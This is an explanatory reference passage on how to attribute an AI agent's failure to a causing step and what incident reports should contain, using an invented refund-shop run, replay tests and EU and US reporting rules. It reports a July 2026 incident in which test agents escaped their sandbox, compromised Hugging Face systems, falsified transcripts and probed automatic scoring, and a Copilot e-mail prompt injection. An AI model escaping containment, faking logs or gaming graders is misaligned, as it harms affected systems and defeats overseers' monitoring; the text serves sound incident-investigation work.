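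Even an imperfect attribution can save work. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* presents a method that predicts an unbroken range of steps instead of a single step. It gives a statistical guarantee that the range will contain the labelled error in at least a chosen share of runs on average, such as 90%, as long as new runs resemble those used for calibration. A developer could then restart the agent just before the range.

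Some evidence also suggests that such diagnoses help with later tasks. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis, even though the method names the labelled step in only about half of the Who&When runs. A simpler method may be enough if only a rough location is needed. *DeFA* came within three steps of the label in 69% to 72% of those runs, and a model that read the whole transcript once did so in 61% to 73%.

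The reply is convincing for repair, where a developer can read several steps and fix whatever is wrong, but weaker for proving what caused a failure. If a list contains both mistakes from the wrong-customer run and the analyst tests them separately, neither correction alone prevents the failure. A list of *sets* of steps would avoid this problem because it can show whether either correction is enough or both are needed.

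### What to report when no step qualifies

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, proposes three verdicts on whether a rule was broken during a run. A violation is *supported* if every course of events that fits the records includes it, *ruled out* if none does, and *unknown* otherwise. A missing record doesn't count as evidence that something didn't happen. In the refund case, if the log shows that the agent opened a policy page but not which version, the claim that it read the outdated one is unknown, even if that is the most likely explanation.

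A supported violation still isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. Han deliberately broke the rule for which evidence a team of agents may use, and the team gave the correct answer in 43 of 72 runs anyway. The analyst therefore needs a separate finding on whether the violation affected the outcome. When that finding doesn't point to a single step, the report can say what the tests did establish:

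| What the analyst found | What to report |
|---|---|
| Only two corrections together rescue the run | both steps, and that neither correction was enough alone |
| Several corrections each rescue the run | all of them, as alternatives |
| The failure rate rises gradually | the range of steps, with the failure rate at each tested point |
| The agent fails about as often from the start | that the agent can't reliably do the task as set up |
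| The first snapshot is already wrong | the inherited fault and, if known, the earlier run that left it |
| A service gave a wrong answer or none | the service fault, and how the agent reacted to it |
| The agent stopped while the goal was still reachable | the missing action and the point where the agent stopped |
| The replays vary too much, or a record is missing | "unknown", with the reruns or records that could settle it |

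A language model that drafts such a report needs explicit instructions about when to answer "unknown". Han compared prompts using identical records and found that a general prompt often led a model to claim more than the records supported, while a prompt that stated the required evidence largely prevented this. The improvement may not carry over to every system. Removing irrelevant records should not change a verdict. The verdict stayed the same in all 287 valid comparisons on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 on a workflow built by other developers.

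## What should an incident report say about the causing step?

If the refund shop reports that opening the outdated policy at step 2 caused the wrong payout, it should also report which page the agent saw, what changed in the shop's records afterwards, and how it tested the suspected cause. People outside the shop can't check the finding without these details. A report that the cause is unknown should include them too.

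*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an incident report on an agent should contain and what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. It begins with the kinds of cause this information has to reveal.

### Causes behind the step

System factors are design choices that stay the same across uses of the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to a particular task or deployment, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe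 behaviour and don't assume an agent thinks like a person.

The refund run could contain all three:

| Kind of factor | In the refund run |
|---|---|
| System | the standing instructions don't tell the agent to check a policy's date |
| Contextual | the knowledge base still contains the old policy |
| Cognitive | the agent treats the old policy as current |

One objection to naming a step is that it hides the causes people are responsible for. If the report includes only the fact that the agent opened the wrong page, the shop may replace the model and leave the page where it is. The table helps because step 2 appears only in the last row, and somebody has to fill in the other two rows.

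It doesn't completely answer the objection. Ezell and colleagues draw on methods from aviation, where investigators classify causes at four levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the influence of the whole organization. Their own three categories don't include a separate one for that top level, so it isn't obvious where to record that nobody at the shop was responsible for removing old policies, or that a manager let the agent pay refunds without approval. A report should therefore also have a line for organizational causes.

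Replay can test some of these causes. An analyst can delete the old page from a copy of the knowledge base, or add a sentence to the standing instructions, and see whether the agent then pays €8. Replay can't show whether a named page owner would have deleted the page, so that evidence has to come from edit histories and interviews. Leaving the step out would still make the report less specific, because "poor governance" fits almost any failure and the step shows which part of governance mattered.

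### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate the report itself from material that developers and operators keep for investigators:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | redacted logs, or the harmless parts that bear on the incident | complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, with times and anonymized identifiers |
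| System | exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as the random seed | documentation of training and testing, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | name, version, possible actions, instructions and access requirements | every call and result, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The closest they come to asking for snapshots is the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In the refund run, that would be the refunds table around steps 4 and 5. They also suggest linking to archived copies of public web pages from the time of the incident. For the shop, an archived copy of the policy page would be the most important item in the file.

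One of their cases shows how little an outsider can conclude without such material. In 2025, security researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an e-mail make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public information that the surrounding software had filtered out neither the instructions nor the harmful output. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two problems call for different repairs.

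A regulator needs other information too. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, compiled a list of components for mandatory reports on behalf of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It covers:

- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, and of what type
- the mechanism of harm, split into technical and other factors
- severity, including how many people the incident affected and whether anyone can remedy it
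- documentation of the AI system
- the purpose, sector, dates, location and existing safeguards
- the people and organizations involved, the response, and an ethical assessment.

A causing step would go under the mechanism of harm, but nothing in the list prompts a reporter to name one. The "other factors" include weak governance, which the three kinds of factor above leave out.

Dixon and Frase also want reports on near misses, in which chance or an intervention prevented the harm. If a clerk had stopped the €16 payout, the shop would have lost nothing, but a report would still show that the old page misleads the agent and that the clerk's check works. Dixon and Frase expect that some facts will not be apparent when the first report is due, and CSET recommends an independent agency that could uncover them later.

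### When a claim about the cause needs a rerun

Neither list specifies how strong the evidence for a cause has to be. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by counterfactual replay, changing only that part of the history. The report should also give the replay agreement, measured for that kind of state and claim.

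How closely the runs must match depends on the claim. If an analyst wants to explain exactly what the agent did in one run, the unchanged replay has to match the original action for action. If the claim is that a correction raises the success rate, restored and live runs need only have similar success rates, within a margin the analyst sets beforehand. The analyst also has to repeat each test in this case.

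They distinguish four ways to change a history, each of which tests a different explanation:

| Change | What it could test in the refund run |
|---|---|
| correct the error | whether the 20% rate led to the wrong amount |
| keep the text but attribute it to another source | whether the agent trusted the policy because it came from the knowledge base |
| substitute harmless text of the same length | whether the sheer length of the history caused trouble |
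| insert an error into a correct history | whether an outdated policy is enough to mislead the agent |

Editing only the agent's history can create a situation that never existed. After step 4, the database contains a €16 draft. If the analyst then changes the policy in the history to 10%, the draft contradicts the corrected policy. The test now measures how the agent reacts to reading the corrected policy when the wrong draft already exists. To measure the full effect of the outdated policy, the analyst has to restart from before step 2.

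Little published research meets this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a running state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. The coders worked from summaries, so the count is rough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own two experiments don't apply the standard either, so it is a proposal that nobody has yet shown to be practical.

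The number of runs needed to test a causal claim depends on how general the claim is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline a study, which they haven't run, of why agents get worse over long histories. It would use 288 states, eight versions of the history and three repetitions. If every version were run on every state, that would make 6,912 continuations per model, enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 percentage points. With 36 to 48 states, it could detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

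A shop that wants to explain one refund needs far fewer continuations. At a hypothetical price of €0.10 each, eighty would cost €8, as much as the shop lost. The larger expense is the engineering time to build a copy of the shop's systems in which the agent can't pay real money. Building the copy makes little sense for a single €8 overpayment, but it does make sense if hundreds of customers have received wrong refunds or if the shop can reuse the copy to test new versions of the agent.

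The rule also lets an operator write "caused" without rerunning anything, if it uses a record-reading method that somebody has tested on representative failures with known interventions, and the error rate was reported. An operator with neither reruns nor a tested method can still publish what it knows and call step 2 the *suspected* cause. It seems reasonable to require this evidence before a report says "caused", though too demanding to require it before an operator can file a report at all.

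### What the law requires

The main EU, Californian and New York rules on AI incidents don't require developers to analyse individual steps. This section describes the rules as adopted, and later amendments may have changed details.

Under the AI Act of 2024, the EU is phasing in separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate the incident, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

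For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to asking for a step-level analysis. Its third draft asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root-cause analysis of the outputs that led to the incident. Ezell and colleagues, who quote this draft, noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis. The final version, from July 2025, keeps both elements and extends the analysis to inputs and any failure of safeguards. Initial reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers have to keep the documentation for at least five years.

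California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law requires a short, plain description of the incident but no root-cause analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

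The refund would not count as a serious incident under any of these rules, so most operators who investigate such a failure do it for their own benefit or their customers'. When a reporting deadline does apply, it will often pass before anyone finishes a set of replays. An early report can describe the states before and after and list the suspected steps, and a later one can add the test results.

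### How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators reconstructed these events from several sets of records.

Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs. OpenAI reviewed records of the agents' test runs and the training before them, and published a table of key events from 20 April to 19 July, with times to the minute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and on more than 70,000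 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board.

Matching records linked the two companies' investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had come across the same account.

Some transcripts lacked a small part of the activity, and when the software reset an agent's container, it erased the most recent entries. METR had to reconstruct the message board's timestamps and could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. There was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also corrected earlier mistakes as they got more data. METR's team first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a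 project and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

Some transcripts were also false in places, because agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while another ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection. The cases it noticed were small tests, but its automated search had missed some, and it couldn't rule out larger ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two refer to different logs. Snapshots taken from outside the agents' environment would have provided an independent check.

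The investigators could not run a counterfactual replay on the model that had driven most of the activity, because METR had no access to it and OpenAI stated that its own researchers had none either. OpenAI had stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before METR's first visit. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited what anyone could establish about causes.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of three conditions: tasks that were impossible to solve, a model trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. Its evidence for the first is an association. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software of its commercial products, and their tendency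 to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. This is better evidence than the association because it is an intervention. However, the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, and it tested a general tendency rather than restarting agents from a state in the actual incident.

The published accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, since many were already convinced that their task had no solution. If METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have been enough to remove the motive. Readers can compare these explanations only because METR published its own.

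No single step caused the incident, so a report could not have named one. Even the earliest suspicious event that investigators find depends on how far back they look. OpenAI's table starts in April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared service that later became the message board, but almost all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later.

OpenAI's chronology also includes organizational causes. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, after a monitoring alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the shared service, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so METR's report isn't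 an independent check on this part.

METR wants outside researchers to examine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects this broader work to take weeks or months, and narrower investigations to supply basic facts sooner.

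### A proposed record for the causing step

The record below is original to this reference and combines these proposals with the tests described earlier. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. It covers only the part of an incident report that deals with the causing step, using the refund run as an example. All names, dates and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected state | one refund of €8, paid; one message announcing €8; ticket closed |
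| Actual state | one refund of €16, paid; one message announcing €16; ticket closed |
| Versions | exact versions of the model, the standing instructions and the agent software |
| Captured | the shop's database before and after all seven steps; every page and tool result the agent received; requests to the payment provider and its replies |
| Not captured | the provider's ledger; the memory of running programs; changes that the agent made and undid within one step |

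The next part lists the candidate steps, with the effect of each one and whether the shop can undo it:

| Step | State difference | Role | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none in the database; the visible history gains a policy with a 20% rate | decisive step | nothing to undo |
| 4 | refund R-907 added: €16, "draft" | first wrong change | yes, until the payout |
| 5 | R-907 goes from "draft" to "paid" | first unrecoverable step | no; the provider refused a recall on 14 May |
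| 6 | message added, announcing €16 | repeats the error | no, but the shop can send a correction |

For the tests, the analyst restored a copy of the shop to its state before step 2 and stopped each run when the agent tried to pay. Each row covers 20 runs.

| What the agent did at step 2 | Runs in which it tried to pay €8 |
|---|---|
| opened the current policy (repair) | 19 |
| opened the outdated policy again (placebo) | 1 |
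| chose again, with the old page deleted | 20 |
| chose again, with the old page still there | 7 |

The repair raised the success rate by 90 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 96. Deleting the old page raised it by 65 points, with an interval of about 38 to 82. The deletion needs its own control because an agent that chooses again sometimes finds the current policy by itself.

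The remaining fields are mostly text:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Replay agreement | 20 of 20 restorations returned the original tool results for steps 2 to 4, ignoring timestamps |
| Rival explanations | A colleague changed the draft: ruled out, because the database log shows only the agent's account. The agent miscalculated 10% of €80: unlikely, because the repair almost always led to €8. |
| Outside conditions | The shop published the current policy on 3 March and left the old page online. Nobody was responsible for removing it. Refunds under €50 needed no approval. |
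| Confidence | High that the outdated policy led to the wrong amount in this run. Moderate that deleting the page would prevent most such errors. Unknown how many other customers received a wrong refund. |

The record gives the number of restorations that matched and the number tried, rather than just calling the restoration "verified", because even 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The check also covers only tool results, so it can't show that the model still behaves as it did on the day of the failure, which matters if its provider has updated it since.

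The confidence entry has several parts because each rests on different evidence. The replays support the claim about this run but provide no evidence about other customers. To check whether others were affected, the shop would have to search its refunds for payments at the old rate.

If the shop had run no tests, it could still have completed the first two tables. It would have written "not tested" under the replays and called step 2 the suspected cause. When two mistakes together caused the failure, each row of the test table should list all the corrections made in that test.

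### What to redact, who may see it, and how long to keep it

The shop can publish the whole record above without naming the customer, because the cause doesn't depend on who complained. The snapshots contain personal data, and the agent's written reasoning may repeat it. A public report should leave out that data, along with passwords, access keys and unrepaired security flaws.

A redaction is a problem when it removes something the conclusion depends on. If the shop deleted the text of the old policy as confidential, a reader could no longer check where the 20% came from. The shop could instead redact everything except the rate and the page's date. For every redaction, the report should state what kind of information is missing and whether it bears on the cause.

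METR's report is a useful model because it makes clear what readers have to trust METR about. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR paraphrased others and marked every paraphrase with curly brackets. METR also states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no other information important to the conclusions.

Different readers could get different levels of access to the full record. The public would get the redacted record, and the affected customer would also get the entries about their own order. An outside investigator would get the logs and snapshots, under a duty of confidentiality. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest also giving investigators access to the same model version and the agent's code, on the developer's premises if necessary. Because they see a danger in letting only a few people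 read the details, they also propose publishing part of the data or regular summaries.

Control over what investigators publish matters as much as their access to records. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove any non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR had a reason to accept limits, since terms that were stricter for companies might discourage them from inviting any investigators. If companies were legally required to allow investigations of serious incidents, investigators would not have to accept such limits to get access.

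Who receives a voluntary report also affects what people will disclose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It treats whether reporters are anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as separate design decisions. A shop employee who knows why the old page stayed online might disclose more to an agency that cannot punish the shop than to one that can.

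Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. They suggest a longer initial period for agents that help with financial decisions or can spend money. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

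The initial retention period for snapshots has to be longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake. The bookkeeper noticed the wrong refund after two weeks, so a shop that deleted its snapshots after seven days would have had nothing to restore. If mistakes are usually found in a quarterly audit, the period has to be longer than three months. Once somebody reports a failure, the shop should suspend automatic deletion for that run and for the knowledge base as it was at the time of the run.

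Snapshots are much less useful for replay once the model that produced the run is no longer available, so an operator who uses a hosted model has a reason to run the tests early, even if the final report isn't due for months. After the tests and any legal dispute are over, the shop can delete the full snapshots, including the customer data in them, and keep the state differences, the policy page, the test results and the redacted record, unless it has a legal duty to keep more.
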